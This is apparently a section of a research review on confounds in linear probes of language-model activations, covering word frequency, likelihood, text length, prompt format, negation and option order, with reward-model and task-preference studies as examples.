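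If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average probability for a token over every position in the training text equals the token's frequency. But the token's likelihood in one context can be far from that average. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave a model unfinished sentences such as "John Lennon is a lead singer of" and recorded the log-probability of the right answer and how often the model got it right. They used these numbers to predict how often the answer occurred in the training text. The predictions had a mean error of 4.2 in the natural logarithm, a factor of about 67, which was hardly better than guessing the average frequency every time.

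Phrase frequency is of limited use because most option descriptions are whole sentences that may never occur in the training text, which would make their count zero. Likelihood is easier to compute for a set of options because a model assigns one to any text, but it does not replace word counts.

### How frequency shapes activations

Earlier work had found that word frequency affects the similarity between vectors in older models that gave each word one fixed vector. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, extended this finding to BERT, an early model that computes a different vector for a word in each sentence. They trained classifiers to recognise which word a vector came from, using one example per word. The classifiers were wrong 40% of the time for words that occurred more than 10 million times in BERT's training text,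 and 3% of the time for words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times.

Common words are harder to recognise because their vectors are more spread out. For each of 500 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten vectors and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that enclosed them. The radius had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. This may be partly because common words tend to have more meanings. The classifiers' error rate was 34% for words with more than ten dictionary senses and 4% for words with one.

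BERT is small by current standards, so these figures may not apply to newer models. If the pattern holds, a probe's score for a common word will tend to vary more with the surrounding sentence than its score for a rare word.

Frequency also affects whether a linear probe can find a piece of information at all. Merullo and colleagues studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they tested whether a single linear formula could replace the model's own computation:

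o ≈ W s + b,

where s is the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). To check the formula, they used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give another answer from the same set, such as "guitar", and counted how often this worked. They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if more than 90% of the edits succeeded.

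Relations consistently reached that level once their subjects and objects had appeared together often enough. The average threshold was about 1,000 joint appearances for a version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for GPT-J with 6 billion and 4,000 for OLMo with 1 billion. It was the same early and late in training. Joint appearances also correlated more strongly with success (0.82) than the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. A model may still know facts that fall below the threshold. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average, and the larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of the stars, but only 44% of the edits worked.

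Merullo and colleagues studied only facts. If the same is true of the qualities that make an option attractive, a linear probe will detect them more reliably for things that people write about often. Its accuracy would then depend on exposure even if it measured only value. Lower accuracy on rare options is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that the probe measures frequency.

A model can process rare and common tokens with the same mechanism even when the circuits found for them differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to perform a task. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, with tokens from four frequency bands. The circuits for different bands had different connections, but a circuit found on one band generally worked on the others. In all but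 the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The experiment did not examine features inside a component, so a probe may still be able to read frequency from the activations.

### How much commoner positive words are

Word frequency confounds a value probe only if it correlates with value across the options. Boucher and Osgood's Pollyanna hypothesis (1969) holds that human communication has a general positive bias. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, found support for it in English, German and Spanish. They used word lists that were emotionally neutral overall and found that people used the positive words more often. They also found that negative words carry more information, meaning that they are less predictable. So positive words tend to have both higher frequency and higher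 likelihood.

Other researchers found a positive bias that hardly depends on frequency. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012), in *Positivity of the English Language*, collected ratings for more than 10,000 of the most frequent English words. Most words were rated positive, and the distribution of ratings was broadly the same at higher and lower frequencies. Dodds, Clark and Desu (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, reported the same for 100,000 words in ten languages. These results mean that English has more positive words than negative ones at every frequency level examined, but they don't show that individual positive words are more common than individual negative ones. Unlike the other two groups, Garcia and colleagues started from balanced word lists, which may explain some of the disagreement.

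Correlations between a word's rated pleasantness and its frequency are mostly small. *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise* covers 24,000 Dutch words, and *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)* and *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)* cover Polish. The highest correlation comes from 150 one-syllable English words in *Emotional reactivity and perspective-taking in individuals with and without severe depressive symptoms*. The last column below converts each correlation r into the chance that the more frequent of two random words is also the more pleasant. This chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π if pleasantness and frequency are both normally distributed.

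| Words | Correlation of pleasantness with frequency | Chance that the commoner word is the more pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 Dutch | 0.01 | 50% |
| 2,902 Polish | 0.06 | 52% |
| 1,586 Polish | 0.18 | 56% |
| 150 English | 0.31 | 60% |

In the worked example with two coordinates, familiarity got almost no weight when it agreed with preference in only 55% of items, so word frequency should have little influence on a value probe across a whole vocabulary. It could have more influence in a researcher's own set of options. The 150 English words were chosen to cover the full range of pleasantness evenly, and a set of options that runs from delightful to catastrophic could by accident have an even stronger link between frequency and pleasantness.

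Word frequency is also related to word length and to how many people know a word. The Dutch ratings correlated more strongly with the share of people who know a word (0.10) than with its frequency. In *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)*, frequency did not predict pleasantness in a regression that included length, while longer words got more negative ratings. An apparent effect of frequency may therefore be an effect of a word's length or of how many people know it.

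### The frequency effect in reward models

Reward models offer the closest test of how frequency affects a learned measure of value. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear readout that turns its final activation into one score. Developers train it on pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The main difference from a value probe is that training changes the whole network, including the readout, rather than the readout alone.

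*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They then related the scores to the logarithm of each word's frequency in a published list based on the British National Corpus, a collection of written and spoken English.

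Most models gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words might be more common, so the researchers ran a second regression that also included each word's sentiment (how positive or negative it is). The table shows how many models had a positive and statistically significant slope for frequency (p < .05).

| Prompt | Frequency alone | With sentiment included |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
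| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Including sentiment lowers the count for the two positive prompts and raises it for the negative one. This is what one would expect if positive words are commoner. Write the second regression as

score = a + b · log(frequency) + c · sentiment + error.

If the regression omits sentiment, the slope for frequency becomes b + c · d, where d is the slope of sentiment on log frequency. Suppose that all variables have the same variance, b is 0.10 and d is 0.18. For "best", positive words score higher, so let c be 0.50. The slope without sentiment is then 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, almost twice the true value. For "worst", positive words score lower, so let c be −0.50. The slope is then 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, and the estimated frequency effect nearly disappears. Including sentiment brings both slopes back to 0.10.

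Sentiment explains much of the apparent frequency effect for "best", but not the effect for "worst". The researchers compare the remaining effect to the mere-exposure effect and suggest that the reward models may have inherited it from the language models they were built from.

The control removes only the part of sentiment that a rating captures and that is linearly related to the score. For the "greatest" prompt, the same study found that scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so a single slope doesn't remove the whole effect of sentiment. Positive and negative words may also differ in other ways. *The emotion potential of simple sentences* cites work by Westbury and others, who concluded that the two groups are distinct sets, with negative words more extreme on average.

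The analysis does not control for word length, number of meanings, how well people know a word, or how suitable it is as an answer. A common noun may be a better reply than an obscure one to both "best" and "worst", and a human rater might agree. If so, part of the frequency slope reflects reasonable judgment rather than bias. The model counts also depend on statistical significance, which is harder to reach with fewer words. Sentiment lists omit many words, so the second regression may have had less data, which could account for part of the fall from ten models to two. British word counts only approximate word frequencies in the models' training data.

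Much besides frequency also influences the scores. For example, one of the highest-scoring answers from the smallest Gemma model was "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, strengthens the case that reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on. The study compared words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "love". When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The log-probabilities of the underlying language models differed in the same way, even before any instruction training.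 The difference also persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data.

A general list of English word frequencies can't explain this result, because a word's listed frequency is the same for every model, while the likelihoods differ between the two families. A probe can therefore still read likelihood even when word frequency is controlled for.

### A probe for preferred word order

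The word "preference" can itself hide a confound, because linguists use it for habits of usage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied pairs such as "men and women", where both orders are grammatical but one is more usual. They took 75 pairs in each of eight languages and counted both orders in large collections of web text. The share of the usual order, with a small correction for low counts, was

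p = (n₁ + 0.5) / (n₁ + n₂ + 1),

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts of the two orders. With counts of 90 and 10, p is 0.896.

They then trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B to predict the distance between p and 0.5, which they call preference strength. The label therefore comes entirely from phrase counts and involves no choice by the model. The predictions of the best probe, at layer 14, had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the true values. A version using only about 12 of the 2,560 coordinates still reached 0.522.

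Yang and colleagues kept all translations of a pair in the same part of the data, so the probe was never tested on a pair it had learned in another language. But they trained on all languages together, and Chinese and Japanese pairs often had nearly fixed orders, so a probe that recognised only the language could have produced part of that correlation. They also argue that the signal reflects an abstract concept because it is strongest in the middle and later layers, whereas surface features peak early. That argument is weak for value probes, since the signal for known names is also strongest in the middle layers.

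Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed how strongly the model favoured one order. Large positive amounts mostly weakened preferences, although the direction's label suggests they should have strengthened them. For "men and women", negative amounts weakened the preference too. A large enough disturbance in any direction might do this, so a comparison with random directions would help show whether the probe's direction is special.

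The experiment is a warning because its probe passed tests that researchers also apply to value probes. It predicted new items, used few coordinates and changed the model's output in steering. Yet a model that usually writes "men and women" need not value men more. Usage can also correlate with value. *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics* cites findings that positive words tend to come before negative ones, and frequent words before rare ones. A probe that detects the usual order of such pairs could therefore appear to detect which item is better.

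### When options are scored by their own probability

Yang and colleagues put the log-likelihoods of the two phrases into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of utilities to find out which order a model favoured. With the log-likelihoods for salt and pepper above, the probability of the usual order is 92%. The method suits a study of usage, but if a researcher used it to label options for a value probe, the labels would measure the likelihood of the text and the probe would learn to predict it. Longer options would also tend to lose, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

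Mazeika and colleagues asked the model to answer with the letter A or B, so the likelihood of a description does not directly enter the label. Likelihood can still affect the activations, so it remains a possible confound if the model tends to choose options with more predictable wording.

An answer's probability also depends on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is on the list of answers, it loses the probability that the model gives to "PC". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) puts an upper limit on this effect. If three options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, only 0.15 is left for all other wordings. Even if all of that belonged to the second option, its total would be 0.45, and the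 first would still rank highest. But if the top two options have 0.05 and 0.03 and the remaining probability is outside the list, other wordings could easily reverse their order.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability in a general context for the same kind of task. For preferences, one could compare "I would most like to receive" with "The next item on the list is". Suppose "a book" has a probability of 0.02 after the first phrase and 0.01 after the second, while "a kayak" has probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001. The book is 50 times as likely as the kayak after the first phrase, but its corrected score is only 2, while the kayak's is 4. The result depends on whether the second phrase is neutral.

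Another way to reduce the effect of a token's general likelihood is to compare its log-probability after opposite questions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* first ranked answers by their log-probabilities in ordinary Gemma models, and words like "The" and "A" came high on many of the lists. The paper then subtracted each token's log-probability after the "worst" question from its log-probability after the "best" question. In the newer and larger models, this began to produce a scale from "Love" to "Despair", similar to the one in the reward models. If a token's log-probability is g + v after "best" and g − v after "worst", where g is its general likelihood and v its value, the difference is 2v and g cancels. In practice, g may differ between the two questions, and then some of it remains.

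A comparison between two models needs a further correction. Christian and colleagues used the difference log q − log p to score how much more probable a token is in the second model than in the first, where p and q are its probabilities in the first and second models. Tokens that are extremely unlikely in both models can dominate this score. A meaningless token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ gets 6.9, while a word that goes from 0.02 to 0.10 gets only 1.6. They therefore multiplied the difference by the average of p and q, which reduces the meaningless token's score to almost zero and gives the word 0.097. This correction makes the score depend on likelihood again, so a rare word can get a low score even if it is much more probable in the second model than in the first.

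## Prompt length, wording and the order of options

Options with equally familiar names and equally common words can still differ in form. One description may be longer than another, follow a different template, contain a "not" or come first in the prompt. A probe can recover all of these differences from activations, though how it does so depends on whether the researcher averages activations over a text's tokens or uses only the last token's.

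### How an activation reveals the form of a text

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, found that a sentence's length can be partly recovered from the average of its word vectors, even though averaging divides by the number of tokens. They represented Wikipedia sentences by the average of fixed word vectors and trained a classifier to sort the sentences into eight length bands. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the classifier did not depend on words typical of long sentences.

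The main clue to a text's length was probably the norm, or size, of its average vector. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, and they cancel more completely when there are more of them. If the coordinates vary independently around zero, the norm shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tokens, so the norm for a 40-token text is about half that for a 10-token text.

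A linear probe can detect an option's length from the average of the token vectors, even though it can't calculate a norm, which requires squaring the coordinates. Suppose every prompt has the same 20 tokens of instructions around the option. The instructions make up 80% of the average with a 5-token option, but only 50% with a 20-token option. As the option gets longer, the average therefore moves away from the mean of the instruction tokens, and the probe can measure that movement with a weighted sum.

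The last token gives no such average, but models keep track of position as they read. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a linear probe on activations after an early layer predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. It also found that the model represents this count along a curve in several dimensions, so a linear probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use a single direction. According to *How Much is Left?* (2026), models also linearly encode how many tokens of their reply are still to come, so a probe applied during a reply could pick up this remaining length.

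Probes detect templates just as easily. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token, using benchmark questions and ordinary user requests matched for length. When another model rewrote the user requests in the layout of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect.

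When Devbunova added rewritten requests and conversational test prompts to the training data, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. However, the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

No statistical correction can separate the effect of the template from that of the label if the two coincide completely. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning, each represented by a different benchmark. Its accuracy fell from 100% to chance after they removed everything in the activations that they could linearly predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that format explains the whole separation. But because each type of reasoning had its own benchmark,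 removing the benchmark also removed the type of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the probe had used. They acknowledge that the correction may have removed genuine signal, and suggest repeating it without the benchmark label.

Negation differs from length and layout because it changes what an option means. In a second experiment, Adi and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether a word occurred in a sentence, given only the vectors for the word and the sentence. All the classifiers did clearly better than chance, so a probe could plausibly detect the word "not". If negated descriptions are mostly unwelcome ("You do not receive a kayak"), a probe can gain accuracy by lowering the score whenever it detects "not".

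That shortcut fails on "The tumour does not grow". Let g be +1 for a good event and −1 for a bad one, let n be 1 if the sentence negates the event and 0 otherwise, and suppose the probe can only add the two:

score = a·g + b·n.

Negating a good event should lower the score, which requires a negative b, but negating a bad event should raise it, which requires a positive b. A linear probe can get both right only if the model has already combined the event and the negation. The last token is a better place to look for this than the average over all tokens, because the average includes tokens that come before "not" and can't reflect it. A test set with both kinds of negated sentence would show whether the probe responds to the word "not" or to the meaning of the sentence.

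### Order effects in a preference evaluator

Reward models can also be sensitive to the position of an option. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct answer among positions A to D. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They then calculated directions for the positions from activations at the last token and removed them. The standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in the most biased model, an older one built on DeBERTa, but hardly changed in Skywork-Llama-8B.

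A position effect can make a preference readout look almost perfect. The clearest example is *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint. Its third version, dated November 2026, withdraws the main results of the first. Kirin tried to predict which of two replies in HH-RLHF a human rater had chosen, using the internal states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The study therefore concerns human preferences rather than the model's own.

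The first version trained an evaluator, a small nonlinear network that takes the activations for both replies and gives a single score. A positive score favours the first reply. During training the two replies came in random order, but in the test the chosen reply always came first. The evaluator was right for 94.9% of the 8,552 test pairs in that order, and for 19.2% when the chosen reply came second. In 75.8% of pairs it favoured the first reply in both orders.

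Kirin separated the two influences by scoring every pair twice. If s(c, r) is the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) the score with the rejected reply first, then

content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)],

order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)].

The score is the order part plus the content part when the chosen reply comes first, and the order part minus the content part when it comes second. The mean order part was +1.26. A pair with that order part and a content part of −0.5, meaning the content favours the rejected reply, scores 0.76 when the chosen reply comes first, so the original test would have counted it as correct.

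The content part was positive, and therefore correct, in 64.7% of pairs. This figure combines the two scores for each pair before deciding which reply wins. Averaging the two accuracies instead gives about 57%, as would a test with random order. Random order stops the bias from favouring the chosen reply overall, but the order part is still in every score and can outweigh a correct content part.

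In the first version, Kirin checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders. This doesn't rule out a large order effect, because an effect that was the same for every pair would give a correlation of exactly −1, whatever its size.

The order effect also made accuracy seem to peak after the second epoch (pass through the training data) and then collapse. This led to the false conclusion in the first version that the learning-rate schedule had preserved the peak.

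| Epoch | Accuracy with chosen reply first | Accuracy of the content part | Mean order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator's ability to judge content barely changed after the first epoch. The preference for the first reply grew and then disappeared.

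A linear probe on the difference between two replies' activations avoids this problem if it has no constant term. Swapping the replies then reverses the sign of the score, so the part of the score due to order is always zero. One of Kirin's two linear probes had this design, but two other faults distorted its results.

### Shared pairs and missing text

The first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe on the difference Δ between the activations of the chosen and rejected replies. Each pair supplied two rows of data, Δ and −Δ, and Kirin split the rows at random between training and test. For a probe without a constant, w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ), so if the probe gets Δ right in training, it also gets −Δ right in the test, even if it has only memorised that pair.

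The same kind of split had the opposite effect on a probe that labelled single replies as chosen or rejected. The probe was right only 21.75% of the time, far below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so a probe that recognised the conversation tended to give the wrong label.

The first version presented the gap between 84.5% and 21.75% as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. When Kirin kept each pair entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and used both probes to rank the same pairs, they scored 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A linear probe cannot settle this question, because scoring the difference between two activations is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting. Nonlinear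 networks can test it, and one given both replies together beat one that scored them separately by 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 1.4. Kirin considers the question unresolved.

The third fault made a probe look worse than it was. The second version of the preprint corrected the split but kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation. The two conversations in each HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, so truncating long conversations removed the only text that could distinguish them. Of 8,000 test pairs, 649 were identical after truncation, including 34 whose full texts were already the same. Their activations were identical too, so the probe gave each pair a score of exactly zero, which the scoring rule counted as an error.

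The second version therefore reported 56.5%. Counting the ties (8.1%) as half correct raises this to 60.6%. The third version kept the last 384 tokens instead and scored 60.6% with activations from all four passes through the layers and 61.5% with the last pass alone.

### Length in preferences and reward models

The corrected probe could still have been measuring length. Kirin tested this with simple rules on the same 8,000 pairs:

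| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer reply | 51.8% |
| Choose the reply with the larger activation norm | 52.9% |
| Logistic regression on differences in length and norm | 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 61.5% |

The probe beat the regression by 8.6 points, so length and norm cannot explain all of its accuracy. Kirin states that these comparisons do not measure how much the probe relies on length in other ways, which would require comparing replies of similar length or adjusting for length statistically. A probe can beat a surface rule and still use the same information. In the worked example with two coordinates, the confounded probe scored 88.4%, compared with 80% for familiarity alone, but familiarity still had a substantial weight in the probe.

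Length can affect Kirin's linear probe. The probe subtracts activations averaged over inputs of different lengths. The shared conversation makes up a different proportion of each average, so it does not cancel exactly. The rules also don't cover other surface properties, such as whether a reply opens with an apology.

How much a probe could gain from length depends on the preference data. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. For *PIKA* (2025), a reward model selected the best of five replies to each prompt. The chosen replies were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning replies to clinical questions were systematically longer, but longer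 replies did not necessarily score higher on safety.

Such differences don't prove that raters like length for its own sake, because a longer reply may contain more useful information. Fein and colleagues tried to keep correctness constant. They collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. They then measured how often five reward models preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. They also calculated a length direction p, the difference between the average activations for expanded and concise solutions, scaled to length 1. To remove it from an activation h, they used

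h − (p · h)p.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Expanded correct solution | Expanded, with length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct one when that was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias, toward shorter solutions. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also cites evidence that balancing lengths in training data can lower a reward model's overall accuracy.

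Removing one direction brought the results for concise and expanded solutions much closer together in four of the five models. Much of the effect therefore lies along a direction that a linear value probe could also detect. The direction may capture more than length, since the expanded solutions also contain more explanation and perhaps more mistakes.

A length effect can also change sign between datasets. Skywork-Llama-8B gave long mathematics solutions lower scores, but on RewardBench2, a broad collection of prompts and replies, its scores had a rank correlation of +0.27 with length. The positive correlation may not be a bias, because the longer replies there may have been better. Still, a value probe that is unaffected by length on one set of options may be affected by it on another.

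### Wording changes the labels

When the labels come from a model's own answers, the form of the question can change them before anyone fits a probe. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that models that handle images and text tend to favour longer answer options. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a preference for long wrong answers over short right ones emerged in the middle layers. If a model also favours longer options when choosing between outcomes, the utilities fitted to its choices will partly reflect length, and even a probe that predicts them perfectly will reproduce that effect.

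Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, tested how far answers about values depend on form. Their "value probing" means questioning a model, not reading its activations. They took 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and compared three ways of getting an answer:

- The token method compares the probabilities of the answer letters.
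- The sequence method compares the perplexities of whole answers, such as "A. Strongly agree".
- The text method samples ten written answers and counts the choices.

Researchers asked each question in three prompt styles. One was plain, one began the model's answer with "Certainly! I would select option", and one included an unrelated example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the options and replaced the letters with numbers. None of these changes affects the meaning of the question, yet all three probing methods often gave a different final answer. Larger models were more stable. Models sensitive to prompt style were generally also sensitive to the order and labels of the options. Even the choice between the token for "A" and the token for "A" with a space before it could change more than half of the answers.

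Shen and colleagues found the sequence method the most robust overall. Part of its advantage may come from its use of inverse perplexity, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which makes differences between options smaller. Suppose a model gives the letters "A" and "D" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and each answer has three more tokens that are certain once the letter is known. The token method gives the two options shares of 89% and 11%. The sequence method takes the fourth root of each probability and gives 63% and 37%. Flatter distributions tend to differ less from one another, so they look more stable on a measure of distance between distributions. The sequence method had the smallest distance for every model, but its final answer changed less often for only some of them.

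A stable label is also not necessarily useful. Shen and colleagues point out that a method would be perfectly stable but uninformative if it always gave every option the same probability. They also had the models rate actions in everyday situations related to the survey questions. In most cases, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with the models' survey answers.

Asking about each pair in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, prevents a position habit from changing which option ranks higher, but the habit can still distort how large the preference appears. Suppose option A has a utility 1 higher than option B, and being first adds 2 to an option's log-odds of being chosen. The model then picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the average, 61%, gives a utility difference of 0.45 instead of 1.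 If further training weakened only the position habit, the fitted difference would grow even though the preference had stayed the same.

A bias term can correct this by estimating the position effect along with the utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB + b·z))),

where z is +1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. In the example, this model would recover the utility difference of 1 and a bias b of 2.

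The same idea applies to leading questions. In an interim research note on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Tim describes fitting Bradley-Terry models to answers from a dataset of 43,960 questions that Zhang and others published in 2025. Each question sets two values against each other, and an automatic grader scores how strongly the answer expresses each one. The wording of some questions favours one value. In one, a volunteer on a cold case asks how police recover deleted files from a suspected child predator's hard drive. The two values are "legal justice" and "experience sharing", and the wording encourages the model to put legal justice first. An answer that does so may reflect the wording rather than a general priority, so the fitted model includes a bias term for such questions.

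In a formula like the one above, z would then indicate which value the wording favours. Using a single b assumes that every leading question has an equally strong effect. If the questions about legal justice have a stronger effect than the rest, part of that effect will still be included in the utility estimated for legal justice. The rankings predicted held-out comparisons with accuracies from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, but we can't tell from those figures whether the correction was sufficient, because a random split leaves the same slant in the test questions.

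## A task-preference probe tested against simpler explanations

A bias term corrects the utilities used to train a probe, but it does not show what information in the activations the probe relies on. Gilg and colleagues ran many tests of this in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They call the probe's weights the preference vector and argue that it is evaluative, meaning that it represents how favourable a task is to the model in its current context. A descriptive vector would represent only what the task is like. For example, a model might represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. Familiarity, word frequency and length are all descriptive properties.

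### Accuracy on new tasks and new topics

The 6,000 tasks came from five sources: WildChat (requests that people sent to ChatGPT), Alpaca (short instructions), MATH (competition problems), BailBench (harmful requests and others that models tend to refuse) and STRESS-TEST (requests in which values conflict). The researchers gave the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and it completed the one it chose. After fitting utilities to these choices, they gave the model each task alone and recorded an activation at the end of the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the ridge probe, 1,000 to set its penalty and 1,000 to test it.

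To test the probe on unfamiliar subjects, the researchers had a language model sort the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and used it to predict the utilities of tasks in the remaining topic. The table gives the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Tasks from a topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

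Leaving out the topic lowers the variance explained from 75% to 70% for Gemma's probe and from 89% to 76% for Qwen's. The probes therefore capture much more than which topics each model likes.

However, the topics overlap. Harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate a model count as separate topics, so a probe trained without the first can still learn from the other two that dubious requests rank low. Gilg and colleagues also pooled the predictions for all topics before calculating the correlation. Pooling would raise the correlation for a probe that placed every mathematics problem above every harmful request, even if it could not rank one mathematics problem against another.

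### How far the text alone predicts the choices

A text-encoder baseline measures how much of this accuracy the content of the tasks can explain. The researcher turns each task into a vector with a separate text encoder, then fits a linear probe to predict the same utilities from those vectors. The encoder never makes the choices, so whatever its probe predicts must come from the text.

The result depends heavily on the encoder. An earlier forum write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used 10,000 training tasks and 12 topics. On topics left out of training, it reported a correlation of 0.82 for the instruction-tuned Gemma, 0.63 for its base model, and 0.35 for a small sentence encoder. The 0.834 in the table comes from a different set of tasks.

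A commenter objected that the encoder had only 22 million parameters and suggested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The author agreed, tried it, and reported that it got "almost all the way" to the base model's performance. If so, the text explains nearly 40% of the variance instead of 12%, and the gap between the encoder and the tuned model shrinks by close to half. The small encoder had made the probe look much less dependent on content than it was.

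The remaining gap between the base model and the tuned one also has more than one possible explanation. The author took activations from the base model at the last token of the task, and from the tuned model at a token that marks the start of a turn. The author acknowledged that tuning may simply teach a model to collect task information at such tokens. The commenter proposed a sharper test with two models. A probe on model A's activations should predict A's choices better than it predicts B's, and better than a probe on B's activations predicts A's. The author planned to try something similar with two sufficiently different models.

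Gilg and colleagues use the 8-billion-parameter encoder throughout. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations outperform it in both correlation and pairwise accuracy, by a wider margin when a topic is held out. This rules out an explanation based only on content that the encoder represents well, but not one based on familiarity or text likelihood, which depend on the model. Gemma's activations can contain information about how familiar a name is to Gemma and how much probability Gemma assigns to a sentence, neither of which the encoder's vector measures directly. A probe could outperform the encoder by using that information.

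In a sweep across Gemma's layers, the probe's correlation rose smoothly from about 0.6 at layer 2 to 0.825 at layer 32, or from 36% to 68% of variance explained. By layer 2 the model has done little more than gather information about which words the prompt contains, so much of the predictable variation probably comes from simple properties such as topic and format. The early and late probes point in nearly unrelated directions, and a probe from one half of the network works poorly in the other, but the late probe may still use topic or format because a model can encode the same property along different directions at different depths.

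### Leaving out a dataset and removing directions

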